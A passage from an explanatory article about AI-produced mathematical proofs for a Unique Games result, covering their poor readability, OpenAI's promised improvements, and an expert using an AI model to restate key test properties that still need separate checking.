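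AI companies could also improve how the proofs are written. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and it promises better citations and exposition in future releases. Readers of the Unique Games paper would have welcomed both. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

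For now, readers may turn to AI to fill the gaps. Moshkovitz couldn't find a clear statement of two key properties of a test that the Unique Games proof relies on. Roughly, these are that correct inputs pass the test and that badly wrong ones usually fail. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for a reasonable version of both, and it put them together from claims scattered across the paper.

Here an AI system fills the gaps for an expert. This may be the only practical way to read some of these papers, and an expert can check a clear statement much more easily than a scattered one. But a Lean proof of the theorem doesn't guarantee that Astra's version of the two properties is correct. Anyone who wants to use the test in another proof would have to check those properties separately, or find them in the Lean code and confirm that they match Astra's version.
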